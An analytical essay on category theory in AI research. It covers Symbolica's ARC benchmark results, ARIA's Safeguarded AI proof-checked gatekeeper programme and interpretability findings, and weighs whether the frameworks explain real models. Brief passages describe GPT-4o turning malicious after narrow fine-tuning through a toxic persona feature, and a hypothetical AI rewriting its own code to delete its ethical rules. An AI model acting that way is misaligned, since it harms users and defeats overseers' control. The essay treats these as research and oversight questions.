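In *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence*, De los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib (2026) propose a way to compare agent architectures. They divide an architecture into three layers and illustrate two of them with a car assembly line. The syntax layer determines the order in which steps can happen. For example, the axle must be in place before the wheels. The knowledge layer specifies how each step is done, such as whether a worker or a robot tightens the bolts.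 The third layer lists constraints that any implementation must satisfy. A concrete agent is a pair of functors that give the syntax and knowledge layers a meaning in another category, much as Tull and colleagues' functors turn a diagram into a model.

The paper's case studies cover four agent designs: reinforcement learning, causal reinforcement learning, schema-based learning and AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined. By its own account, the paper concentrates on architectures and treats implementations only briefly, with a sketch of a reinforcement learner that keeps its values in a table. It leaves the evaluation of agents' performance to the wider research programme.

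Comparing designs could still be worthwhile, because researchers often describe similar agents in incompatible notation. But if two assistants run the same loop of planning, acting and checking on different language models, the framework treats them as two agents with the same architecture. De los Riscos and colleagues would tell them apart by how fully each one satisfies properties such as stability or sample efficiency. Researchers would still have to establish this through a proof about the particular agent or an experiment, and only then would they discover any difference between the two assistants.

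*Categorical Foundations of AI Agents* (Wang, 2026) starts closer to current products. It separates an intelligence phase, in which a user and a language model work out a plan for several agents, from an execution phase, in which the agents carry it out. It defines separate categories and algebraic laws for each phase. No chapter is devoted to an experiment or to comparing existing agents.

Wang represents a transformer as a collection of labelled steps, some of which must come before others. The labels come from a list of 20 kinds of operation, such as word embedding and layer normalisation. A trained model and an untrained copy go through the same steps in the same order, so with these labels they are the same object.

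The definition also excludes a common arrangement of steps, in which A comes before both B and D, C comes before D, and there are no other connections. Language models contain this arrangement if we draw them one token at a time. The first token's data affect the results at both the first and second positions, while the second token's data affect only the result at the second position, because no position uses data from later tokens. Wang's list avoids the problem by treating an operation on a whole sequence as one step. But the diagram then no longer shows which tokens can influence which, and an engineer would need that information to trace how a malicious instruction in a document reached an agent's next action.

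## Companies, institutes and public money behind the work

Several papers in this field, including Wang's framework for AI agents, have a single author. Turning such mathematics into software others can use takes salaried staff. Venture capitalists, the British government and a quantum computing company have paid for such staff, although the best-known results from one of these investments make no visible use of category theory.

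### Symbolica's changes of direction

George Morgan, a former engineer on Tesla's self-driving software, founded Symbolica around 2022. He doubted that enlarging existing kinds of network would produce machines that reason. According to Fortune (2024), the investor Vinod Khosla gave him $2 million in 2023 to show that category theory had a practical use. The mathematician John Baez repeated this account in a blog post, *Machine Learning Jobs for Category Theorists* (2024).

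Symbolica's research leads, Paul Lessard and Bruno Gavranović, publicly corrected it that April. They wrote that the $2 million was for work on symbolic reasoning, and that the original plan was hypergraph rewriting. Hypergraph rewriting repeatedly replaces one pattern with another in a graph whose edges can each join any number of nodes. The company hoped this would make learning more efficient but eventually found it unviable. It turned to categorical deep learning, the theory of architectures set out in *Position*, only in late 2023, just after Gavranović finished his doctoral thesis on the subject.

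The larger investment came after this change. Tong reported in *Symbolica raises $31 million to develop AI systems to compete with OpenAI* that Khosla Ventures led the round, and VentureBeat put the total, including the earlier money, at $33 million. Lessard and Gavranović, the research leads, attributed the investors' confidence partly to early progress on the categorical research. They also credited a text model that Symbolica's engineers had developed independently of that research and that, unlike GPT-style models, didn't generate text one token at a time.

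Morgan told VentureBeat that the company was working on a general description of how to generate architectures, more than on any particular model. Semafor's *Early OpenAI investor bets on alternative Sam Altman's approach to AI* (2024) described a specific product, an AI coding assistant built on a new machine learning method.

Baez (2025), in *Category Theorists in AI*, wrote that Morgan had hired several category theorists, including Dominic Verity and Neil Ghani, but still preferred hypergraphs. According to Baez, Morgan fired some of them after continued disagreements, and another resigned. This is a second-hand account of a private dispute, and Baez added that nondisclosure agreements prevent those who left from discussing it.

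### The ARC scores

Symbolica's best-known results came in 2026 from software called Agentica. The first was on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few pairs of input and output grids and apply it to a new input. Symbolica's *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026) describes how the program gives a language model a Python session that stays open, so the model can write a rule as code, run it on the example grids, find where it fails and revise it. The model can also start up to nine further agents on each attempt and give them parts of the problem.

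The language models came from Anthropic (Opus) and OpenAI (GPT). Symbolica ran the program on the 120 public puzzles and compared it with each model working alone:

| Language model | Score alone | Score with Agentica | Cost per puzzle alone | Cost per puzzle with Agentica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 28.15% | 49.58% | $1.37 | $10.40 |
| GPT-5.2 | 53.33% | 70.27% | $2.05 | $5.03 |
| Opus 4.6 | 79.03% | 85.28% | $3.81 | $6.94 |

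(Symbolica's own chart gives GPT-5.2 a score of 59.81% alone, but that is for a subset of 107 puzzles.)

Most of the headline score of 85.28% comes from Opus 4.6, which scored 79.03% without Agentica. Agentica eliminated about 30% of the failures for each Opus model and 36% for GPT-5.2, though some of that improvement may come from the extra computation it used. Symbolica presents the ability to start further agents as a key difference from rival programs. But it also cites a similar program without that ability, by Chakravorty and colleagues, which scored 68.33% with GPT-5.2, less than two points below Agentica.

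ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games whose rules the player has to discover. Symbolica's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports an unverified average score of 36.08% on the 25 public games for Agentica using Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 alone had scored about 0.25% and cost $8,900, compared with $1,005 for Agentica, so the program around the model seems to have mattered much more here than on the puzzles. Agentica scored above 65% on eight games and below 10% on eight others.

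Category theory played no visible part in either result. Symbolica attributes the first score to the persistent Python session and delegation to other agents, and the program that produced it is 350 lines of ordinary Python. The nearest thing to a connection is that Agentica checks the types of the values its agents handle. Type theory is closely related to category theory, but programmers have used type checks for decades without category theory.

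François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, objected that the program was specific to the benchmark. Symbolica calls its strategy domain-agnostic and says that "in theory" it should work for any complex reasoning task. The claim is plausible, because an open Python session can be used for more than grid puzzles. But both scores come from ARC tests, which have public examples that the developers could study, so the scores aren't evidence against Chollet's objection.

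Symbolica released a public beta of Agentica on 19 March 2026, which lets users describe a task in plain English and leave an agent to work on it. All of Symbolica's posts from December 2025 to March 2026 concern Agentica, but the company's website still described a different goal in June. In *Neural + Symbolic*, Symbolica promises a program-writing engine on a "proprietary non-LLM categorical architecture", admits that the problem remains unsolved, and calls Agentica a first step. Agentica runs on other companies' language models, so its scores are not evidence about that architecture.

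### Why Safeguarded AI wanted a common language

The largest public investment is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple, its first director, wanted guarantees about AI systems that testing can't give, because a test covers only the situations somebody thought to try. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) proposed a "gatekeeper" instead. AI would help people build a mathematical model of the environment where a system will work and specify what counts as safe there. Another AI would search for a proof that the system meets the specification. People would switch the system on only after a simple, trusted program had checked the proof.

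One of his sample specifications allows at most a 1 in 10,000 chance that an AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. Suppose the AI controls a power grid and causes such harm in 50 out of every million possible summers. That is a 1 in 20,000 chance, so it meets the specification. If it causes such harm in 200, it fails, even if it prevents harm in 5,000 others, because the formula gives no credit for prevention. Whether prevention should count is an ethical question, but the formula makes the choice explicit.

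Such a specification refers to people and power cuts as well as a network's inputs and outputs, so it needs a model of the world. Specialists who use different mathematical languages may write different parts of that model. In Dalrymple's example, a lockdown during an epidemic changes the demand for electricity. An epidemiologist may describe infections as a random process, while an engineer may describe the grid with differential equations. Somebody has to connect the two models to check a grid controller during a lockdown. Dalrymple therefore wanted a language in which people could write many kinds of models and join them. He didn't want the programme to fix a list of what exists in the world, because he thought no such list would be complete.

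Category theory suits this task because compositional models already separate a diagram of parts from the mathematics that gives each part a meaning. The Topos Institute team's approach, *double categorical systems theory*, uses categories with two kinds of arrow. One kind connects systems to each other, and the other compares systems, such as a detailed model of a battery and a simpler one. Squares relate the two kinds of arrow, and can express the condition that simplifying the battery model and then connecting it to the grid gives the same result as connecting it first and then simplifying.

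A proof is only as reliable as the model, however good the language. Hedges recognised this limit for invariant preferences. Dalrymple accepted it and wanted teams of people to audit every model, which is another reason the language has to be readable.

### The theorists and what they have produced

ARIA funded 22 theory projects, of which 15 were active and seven closed in August 2026. (A closed project may simply have finished.) Not all of them use category theory. Others work on probabilistic verification, for example, or on mathematical theories of learning. Baez picked out nine as category theory early in 2025:

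| Project leaders | Aim | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fabio Zanasi | Complete rules for string diagrams of random processes | Closed |
| Ohad Kammar | A core language for random processes | Closed |
| Jade Master and Zans Mihejevs | A programming language that can express functors and Kan extensions | Closed |
| David Jaz Myers | Joint modelling of the setting in which an AI will work | Active |
| Matteo Capucci | A logic for relating different specification languages | Active |
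| Sam Staton | Bounds on the probability of unsafe behaviour | Active |
| Filippo Bonchi | Bounds on how differently two systems can behave | Active |
| Amar Hadzihasanovic | Diagrams for systems that switch between modes | Active |
| David Corfield | Links between modal logic, types and causality | Active |

The projects brought together an unusually large group of category theorists and software engineers. Baez (2025), in *Safeguarded AI Meeting*, counted 50 of them in Bristol that August and described their task as building "a mathematical box that can contain a powerful genie". In November, 60 people met in Edinburgh.

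ARIA intended the theorists to jointly produce a single dissertation-length definition of the languages. Baez wrote in another Azimuth post, *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), that Myers's team had the job of integrating all the different formalisms, which he thought would be a huge task. The definition was still a goal in May 2026, almost two years after work began. Ammann's revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, lists it among the things the programme aims to deliver before closing at the end of 2027.

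Individual results have appeared in the meantime. Ammann's reading list includes a 2026 paper by Capucci and Myers on combining Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove that a system settles down. Two systems that each settle on their own may not settle when connected. Suppose each of two generators halves its own error every second but also picks up a fraction of the other's. If both errors start at 1, they fall to 0.7 after a second when the fraction is 20%, but grow to 1.2 and keep growing when it is 70%. A proof about one generator therefore needs explicit assumptions about the other, which have to be checked before the proof can be used for the pair.

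### How the programme changed

The original programme had three parts. The theorists and software developers would build the tools, a separate organisation would train AI systems to use them, and other teams would apply the result to problems such as balancing electricity grids. ARIA set aside £18 million for the training and, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, planned to spend £14.2 million on the software and its user interface.

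Dalrymple cancelled the £18 million award in November 2025, shortly before the final applications were due. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that commercial models had improved faster than he expected and would soon have many of the necessary skills anyway. He had already thought he would probably choose none of the applicants. ARIA redirected the money to the tools, which increased its investment in the mathematics.

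ARIA then changed the applications too, dropping a planned second round of work on physical systems and turning to cybersecurity. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports £22 million for eight projects that will test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. ARIA opened another call for such projects in September 2026.

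These changes reflected fading hopes for cooperation on AI. Dalrymple had hoped that rival AI developers would agree to use their most powerful systems only behind gatekeepers. His simple game-theoretic model suggested they might agree if this could make the world safe within 15 years and still yield more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI. By 2026, Ammann considered timely international agreement less likely and made resilience to attacks and failures the main aim.

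The new plan is easier to test. A proof can show that a firewall always blocks forbidden traffic, under stated assumptions about its hardware, whatever the AI that wrote the firewall intended. Ammann cites an American military programme as an encouraging precedent. Its software, parts of which were formally verified, withstood sustained attacks by expert hackers, even on a helicopter with a crew. But those successes came before ARIA's categorical tools existed, so they support formal verification and not category theory in particular.

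In the revised thesis, "categorical and diagrammatic foundations" are still the bet for the common language. Ammann wants it to be a counterpart to the relational model of 1970, on which most of the world's databases came to rely. Its treatment of neural networks starts from their being continuous functions, which is enough to state a safety claim about a controller. The programme's tools may eventually prove what a network will do within a model of its surroundings, but they are not designed to explain how the network does it.

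### Topos, Quantinuum and other employers

The Topos Institute in Berkeley does mathematical research and specialises in category theory. Its British branch, Topos Research UK, grew out of the ARIA grant to Myers's team. The institute is also a main contributor to AlgebraicJulia, an open-source collection of tools for scientific modelling. In this work, functors turn a diagram of a system into code that runs, as the institute's *Collaborative modelling* explains.

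Its most accessible product is CatColab, a website where people build models together. Patterson announced it in *CatColab* (October 2024) as a way to open up category-theoretic modelling languages to more people. One kind of model it supports is the causal loop diagram, in which each arrow has a plus or minus sign. For example, more rabbits lead to more foxes (plus), and more foxes lead to fewer rabbits (minus). The product of the two signs is minus, so the loop tends to correct itself. The rule that assigns signs to paths is a functor, because the sign of a joined path is the product of the signs of its parts, but users don't need to know this.

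CatColab is under active development. Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.5* (2026) reports 96 merged sets of changes in the 97 days before the March release, though this count doesn't show how many people use the software. The institute also sells consulting on CatColab, which could give it a better sense of demand. It has also made its case to AI safety researchers. In a 2024 talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Kris Brown discussed how category theory might help make AI systems interpretable and adaptable.

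Quantinuum funds work much closer to interpretability. Its compositional AI group produced the text circuits that researchers could examine box by box. Tull, Lorenz and colleagues also wrote their general account of compositional interpretability there. The group's most widely used release is lambeq, an open-source Python library from 2021 that turns sentences into string diagrams and then into quantum circuits. Other researchers use it for experiments in quantum language processing, still a small field.

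Several companies have hired category theorists for AI work without making category theory their main business. Baez lists SandboxAQ, where Tai-Danae Bradley works, and VERSES, where two researchers work on compositional methods for approximate Bayesian inference. Conexus uses functors to move data between databases and to check the output of language models. Toby St Clere Smithe, one of the two VERSES researchers, added that Paul Wilson was building a start-up, Hellas, on his compiler catgrad.

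### Who uses the work

Baez thinks category theorists are moving into AI "because that's where the money is". The sums partly support him, but most of the money doesn't pay for explaining trained models. Symbolica's investors wanted a better way to build AI, and ARIA wants proofs about software and control systems. Quantinuum is the clearest exception, but its experiments used models its own researchers had designed to be interpretable.

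Methods that researchers can run on a benchmark tend to appear at machine learning conferences. NeurIPS, one of the largest, published both natural graph networks and neural sheaf diffusion. More theoretical work often goes to specialists in logic and programming languages. *Backprop as Functor* appeared at a logic conference, and the account of training by Cruttwell and colleagues appeared at a European symposium on programming, so an interpretability researcher could easily miss both.

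Researchers at Google DeepMind helped write *Position*, but that paper is about designing architectures. There is little public sign that the interpretability teams at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind use categorical methods to study their models, though they may use methods that they don't publish. So far, researchers who use category theory have taken more ideas from these laboratories than they have supplied. Gauderis and colleagues, for example, used their framework to classify attribution graphs, which Anthropic's researchers had already developed and applied without it.

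ARIA's tools could also reach AI companies through model training. Dalrymple expects the companies to want hard new training problems, and the programme will release its tools as open source. A model learning to write proofs gets feedback from a proof checker, which is harder to fool than a set of tests because it covers every case. If companies used the tools this way, it would be to improve their models' formal reasoning, and their interpretability teams might never need them.

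## Do these frameworks tell us anything about real models?

An interpretability team at an AI company has little reason to learn a new branch of mathematics unless it helps to explain the models the team works on. A general argument concludes that category theory hasn't done so yet:

1. A framework that fits every network reveals nothing particular about any of them.
2. Where researchers have proved a theorem with such a framework, they could usually have proved it without category theory.
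3. Researchers have rarely used the frameworks to predict what a trained model will do.
4. Therefore, the frameworks have not yet contributed to our understanding of real models.

Some category theorists accept versions of these premises themselves, so the dispute is mostly about how much follows from them.

### A language that fits every network

The generality is deliberate. In a footnote to *Position*, Gavranović and colleagues explain that categorical deep learning is meant to be a "Theory of All Architectures", and that "algebraic" in the paper's full title describes the theory.

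Such ambitions can lead people to expect too much. In *The mythology of category theory* (Cook, 2026), the consultant John Cook quotes Qiaochu Yuan, who says category theory is straightforwardly useful for some purposes but its "mythology" is mostly wishful thinking. Cook interprets the mythology as the belief that the theory can produce specific outputs without specific inputs.

Baez gave a similar warning in *Discussion* (Kimmey, 2024), where a newcomer from business asked category theorists about *Position*. He replied that the theory is so general that applying it to a new problem takes a lot of work by a team with experts in both the theory and the problem. His own modelling project had run for about 14 years and took off only in the last four, after he began working with epidemiologists and computer scientists. He called *Position* a sketch of a plan and expected commercial results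 to take at least a year or two.

A general principle that holds for every network can still lead to a specific conclusion about one of them once somebody adds a measurement. For example, no later layer can separate two inputs that an earlier layer has merged. This principle alone doesn't describe any particular network, but once somebody has seen which inputs the absolute-difference network merges, it rules out the rival account in which the hidden layer finds the larger input. Probability theory likewise applies equally well to fair and loaded dice, and a casino can still use it to detect a loaded one.

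The premise does count against papers that offer only a framework. Wang's definition treats a trained transformer and an untrained copy as the same object, so it leaves out the weights that a researcher would need to measure.

### Proofs that could do without it

In October 2025, a master's student posted *Papers Where CT Is Essential For Theoretical Results in AI?* (Pierre R, 2025) on an online forum of category theorists, asking for help. The student had approached the department's only category theory professor about a thesis, and she had asked whether category theory is mainly a concise language for describing constructions in AI or whether its theorems are essential to any hard result about neural networks or algorithms. As the student remembered it, she compared this with Hopf algebras, algebraic structures that mathematicians can't classify without category theory.

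Nobody in the discussion named a paper. The closest suggestion was to look through the slides from that year's applied category theory conference.

Ryan Wisnesky, who leads the database company Conexus, answered that category theory applies to any system that composes, just as group theory applies to any system with symmetries. He added that people often don't have to use it, "simply because of human cleverness". He gave an example from database research, where a major goal about 20 years ago was to find out which logic programming languages are closed under composition, meaning that combining two programs always gives another program in the same language. The people working on this didn't think of it as category theory.

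Many results in AI fit his description. Garrabrant's theorem about control and observation needs only sets, as does Floridi and colleagues' theorem about ambiguous prompts. Even the uniqueness theorem for functorial clustering reduces to inequalities between distances.

We learn the same thing about a real model from a theorem whether or not another proof of it exists. Whether there is another proof matters more to a researcher deciding whether to spend months learning category theory.

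Proofs also look easier in hindsight. In *How category theory is applied* (2019), Cook quotes the philosopher Colin McLarty, who says that category theory "clears away tangled multitudes of individually trivial problems" and so makes the hard ones visible. Once somebody has found the hard problem, others can often solve it in plainer terms and forget that category theory helped them see it.

It matters whether the categorical idea came first. Cook suspects that many supposed applications of category theory are "post hoc glosses" on ideas that people discovered in a more concrete setting. In *Applied category theory*, he gives LINQ, Microsoft's system for writing database queries inside ordinary programs, as a counterexample, because its designer told him that categorical thinking had guided the design. AI has a few similar cases, such as Elliott's differentiation algorithm and de Haan's graph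 networks, but both are methods, and neither explained an already trained model.

### When nobody mentions the mathematics

Baez gave the student a different answer. He finds that applied category theory is often more useful for building software than for its theorems, which "often merely show that the software makes sense". He had said something similar in August 2024 in *Evil*, a discussion Magnus began about whether applied category theory could do harm. In his view, mathematics becomes applied when it affects people who don't care about it, and the crucial step is "when you no longer need to mention the math".

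This is a sensible goal for a software project but hard to use as a test of success, because an interpretability team that never mentions category theory may be using tools built on it or may not be using it at all. A tool may also use little of the theory it came from. Most people who run UMAP never mention fuzzy simplicial sets, but the program itself has dropped much of the theory behind it. To tell these cases apart, someone has to examine the software and check whether it would work differently if the theorem were false.

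Others in the 2024 discussion were less hopeful. Cole Comfort called it "a delusion of grandeur" to believe that category theorists' research is likely to be useful outside academia, though he conceded that he might be naive. Rémy Tuyéras, who co-wrote *Backprop as Functor*, said that to win over a field whose members don't want to learn the theory, its advocates have to turn it into software, then benchmark that software and show that it beats everything else available.

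In Fiorini and colleagues' benchmark, sheaf networks didn't match the strongest baseline on any dataset. Hardly anyone has benchmarked these frameworks in interpretability. Grant and Wang did compare their method with another, but the other method was designed for a different purpose.

### Predictions about trained models

The premise about prediction is the most damaging of the three, and it is largely correct. The best exception is the Quantinuum experiment. Duneau and colleagues examined their model's boxes and concluded that it had merged two pairs of directions. When they changed the endings of the stories, its accuracy fell and rose as they would expect from that. But the model was small, with one qubit to track each person's direction. Kamitani's comparison of brains and vision networks involved larger models but no interventions. Researchers who weren't using category theory proved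 that a complex enough translation can match almost any algorithm to almost any network, which bears directly on the categorical definitions.

James Deikun, replying to the student, attributed this to the state of AI in general. He thinks hardly any theoretical results apply to the systems people use, because engineers proceed by "vibe-guided experimentation" and deploy what works. He wrote that there are probably no important results that essentially use category theory, but that this is very little evidence about whether such results are possible.

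Other people make the same complaint about theories with a much longer record in the field. In *around machine learning*, a 2021 discussion with Baez and others, Evan Patterson explained that learning theorists try to prove limits on how much worse a model will do on new data than on its training data. He said the limits they can prove for complex models are usually too loose to be useful in practice, and that nobody was close to analysing realistic deep networks this way. The Gradient's *Shape, Symmetries, and Structure* says that mathematics and statistics once guided machine learning research but now struggle to explain its latest advances.

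Deikun's reply explains why the premise is true but doesn't refute it. The reply is less persuasive because engineers can predict some things about large models. They routinely fit a curve to the losses of small training runs and use it to forecast the loss of a much larger one. These scaling laws are rules of thumb with little theory behind them, but they give numerical predictions that can be proved wrong.

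Advocates can also argue that the field needs more time. In the 2021 discussion, Baez called all the applications to machine learning he had listed "research in progress". Hedges said it wasn't clear to him what the real benefit was, and the best case he could make was that a common language would help people get through the "frankly silly" amount of literature. Five years later, the argument for more time is weaker for work on training and architectures, but it is still reasonable for most of the interpretability frameworks, which date from 2024 or later.

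Alignment theorists also defend their work by arguing that nobody can experiment on a superintelligence that doesn't exist. A commenter makes this point under *agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy*, a post about mathematical theories of agency. Another commenter asks why people haven't applied those theories to current language models, for example to find out whether ChatGPT uses one of the proposed decision theories or how Gemini updates its beliefs. The second commenter has the better argument, because a theory that covers every possible agent also covers the ones we have. A theorist could reply that today's models aren't agents in the relevant sense, but should then be able to name the condition they fail. A theorist who uses Cartesian frames can't make that reply, because any function of two inputs is a Cartesian frame.

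The frameworks have contributed very little to understanding the models people use, and none of these replies refutes that. The original conclusion is slightly too strong, though, because a handful of small findings do exist.

### What interpretability found without it

Researchers at the large AI companies have learned a good deal about their models by other means. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), an Anthropic team studied Claude 3.5 Haiku with attribution graphs. They found that when the model adds 36 and 59, it uses two parallel paths, one that estimates the answer and one that computes its last digit. If the estimate puts the answer between 88 and 97, for example, a last digit of 5 means it must be 95.

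Commuting squares describe these routes well. The last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so that square commutes for every pair. The square for rounding to the nearest ten doesn't always commute. Both 31 + 31 and 34 + 34 round to 30 + 30, but their sums round to 60 and 70. The rough route therefore can't summarize addition exactly, which is why the model needs something else as well.

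The square also suggests a way to check whether the second route tracks only last digits. If it does, replacing the features it takes from 36 with those from 16 or 86 should leave the answer unchanged, while using those from 37 should make the answer end in 6. A categorical framework could have helped the team choose such tests and state what they would establish, but school arithmetic could have done the same. The framework wouldn't have found the two routes, which the team discovered from the attribution graphs.

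The same paper contains something very close to an interchange intervention. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activates features for Texas on the way to answering "Austin". When the team replaced those features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Lorenz and Tull's definition of abstraction covers this experiment, and using it would encourage researchers to test many pairs of prompts and report how often the swap fails. Geiger's group had already introduced that kind of score without category theory. The Anthropic team's main reservation was that their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

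OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) matters more directly to alignment. Training GPT-4o on wrong answers in one narrow area, such as health advice, could make it behave maliciously on unrelated subjects. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's activations before and after this training, and found a feature they associated with a toxic persona. Strengthening this feature in the original model produced the malicious behaviour, and weakening it in the retrained model reduced that behaviour.

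In categorical terms, the two versions of GPT-4o are two functors on the same diagram. The autoencoder revealed the persona feature, which the obvious categorical comparison would not have done. That comparison leaves every activation as it is and checks which squares commute. Retraining usually changes most of the weights a little, so nearly every square would fail, and the failures would not single out the feature.

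A third finding is more compatible with the theory. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), from researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, examined how several open models represent the characters they can play. In each model, the main direction of variation tracked how closely the model was acting like its usual helpful assistant. Keeping activations from drifting too far along this direction made the models' behaviour more stable.

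The claim that different models share such an axis could be tested with the kind of test Kamitani used on brains. Researchers could fit a translation from one model's activations to another's and check whether changing the character before translating gives the same result as changing it afterwards. This would test whether changing the character has corresponding effects in both models, not just whether they rank the characters in a similar order.

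### How forums receive informal theories

Many categorical ideas about alignment never become papers. In the 2024 discussion, Noah Chrein proposed that alignment needs mechanistic interpretability, that interpretability needs a general theory of how systems represent knowledge, and that such a theory needs category theory. The next replies went back to the earlier topic. The second claim is the weak one, because the teams at Anthropic and OpenAI made their discoveries without such a theory.

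*AI Alignment from a Category-Theoretic Point of View* (Moby-Dick, 2026), which appeared under a pseudonym in March 2026, makes a more specific proposal. It points out that an AI able to modify its own code could delete any ethical rules built into it. It suggests that "lative logic", which Patrik Eklund developed with heavy use of category theory, might help by preventing a system from rewriting its rules once they are introduced.

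Two people replied, but neither assessed the idea. Baez recommended the Safeguarded AI programme, though he added that it isn't exactly about alignment. Jonty Male recommended agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are, where he sees growing use of tools from applied category theory.

The proposed logic can forbid certain steps only within a program that follows it, so an AI with access to its own code might replace that program with another. Preventing this takes ordinary security measures, such as denying the AI permission to change its code. The proposal is also hard to apply to current language models, because whatever values they have are spread across their weights rather than written down as rules that a logic could protect.

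LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of alignment takes place, has received far more informal theories since people began writing them with language models. In *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, eggsyntax (2025) lists the warning signs: a language model has confirmed that the discovery is important, the author has no peer-reviewed work in the area, and the theory combines several fields in novel terms, often including "recursive", "emergent" or "coherence". The post advises authors to show the theory to a model that hasn't seen it, without saying whose it is, and then to preregister a specific prediction and run an experiment that could refute it.

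This advice isn't specific to category theory, but it is unusually easy to avoid with a categorical theory because the post exempts pure mathematics from the experiment. Someone can define a category for almost any subject without making a mistake, so a theory of alignment can be correct as mathematics and still make no claim about any AI. Some rejected posts are much easier to dismiss because they make errors such as adding quantities measured in different units.

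One commenter on eggsyntax's post had been working on a theory in the style of early cybernetics, using a language model to help organise the reasoning, and felt "crushed and humiliated" on recognising the project in the list. The experts the commenter wrote to never replied, and the commenter eventually decided to prepare a paper for peer review, since reviewers would at least have to read it. Another commenter, who reviews conference papers, often sees results that are correct but not interesting.

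LessWrong's updated policy requires authors to put text that a language model wrote or substantially edited in labelled blocks, and its software rejects posts that score too high on a detector. LessWrong says this is because readers treat a post as testimony about what its author believes. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that he dictates many of his posts and has a model tidy them up. The moderators replied that the posts he had in mind would pass. The policy may save moderators' time, but it only tests who wrote the text, and a categorical theory written entirely by hand can be as empty as one written by a model.

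### What a fair test would look like

To show that a categorical framework helps us understand real models, researchers would need to state in advance a prediction and the result that would count against the framework, then test the prediction on a trained model and compare it with a baseline that doesn't use the framework. Charlie Steiner objected to a similar list by eggsyntax, arguing that people can do science without a hypothesis or an experiment, for example by explaining existing results or building equipment. He is right, and a new theorem about networks in general needs no such test, but a claim to explain trained models does.

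The baseline is easy to get wrong. Suppose researchers divide the question about Dallas into two steps, from city to state and from state to capital. The square for the first step fails on 4% of prompts and the square for the second on 3%. Composing the squares predicts that the whole summary will fail on at most 7%. But anyone who assumes that the two steps fail independently can multiply 0.96 by 0.97 and predict a failure rate of 6.9% without using category theory. No realistic experiment could distinguish between these predictions, so a successful prediction would not show that category theory had helped.

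Grant and Wang's work is a better candidate. Their score, computed from squares of paraphrases and layers, seemed to track how many facts a model loses under steering, but they tested this on only six models.

A test could use 20 open models that weren't in the original study, from as many different families as possible, because models from one family share much of their training. The researchers would choose the layers, the sentences and the strength of the steering, compute the scores, and publish the predicted ranking before steering the models and counting the facts each one lost. With 20 models, two unrelated rankings have a correlation above 0.45 about one time in 40, so a result below that would be a clear failure.

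A higher correlation wouldn't be enough to show that the part of the score that comes from sheaf theory adds anything. The full score would also have to predict the damage better than simpler baselines. One is the average size of a model's activations, which might predict just as well because adding the same vector disturbs a model more if its activations are small. Another is the number of parameters. A third is Grant and Wang's measurements along the edges, without the squares.

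The researchers should also compute the score on untrained copies of the same models. If the untrained copies had the same scores in the same order, the score would reflect the models' architecture rather than what they learned in training.
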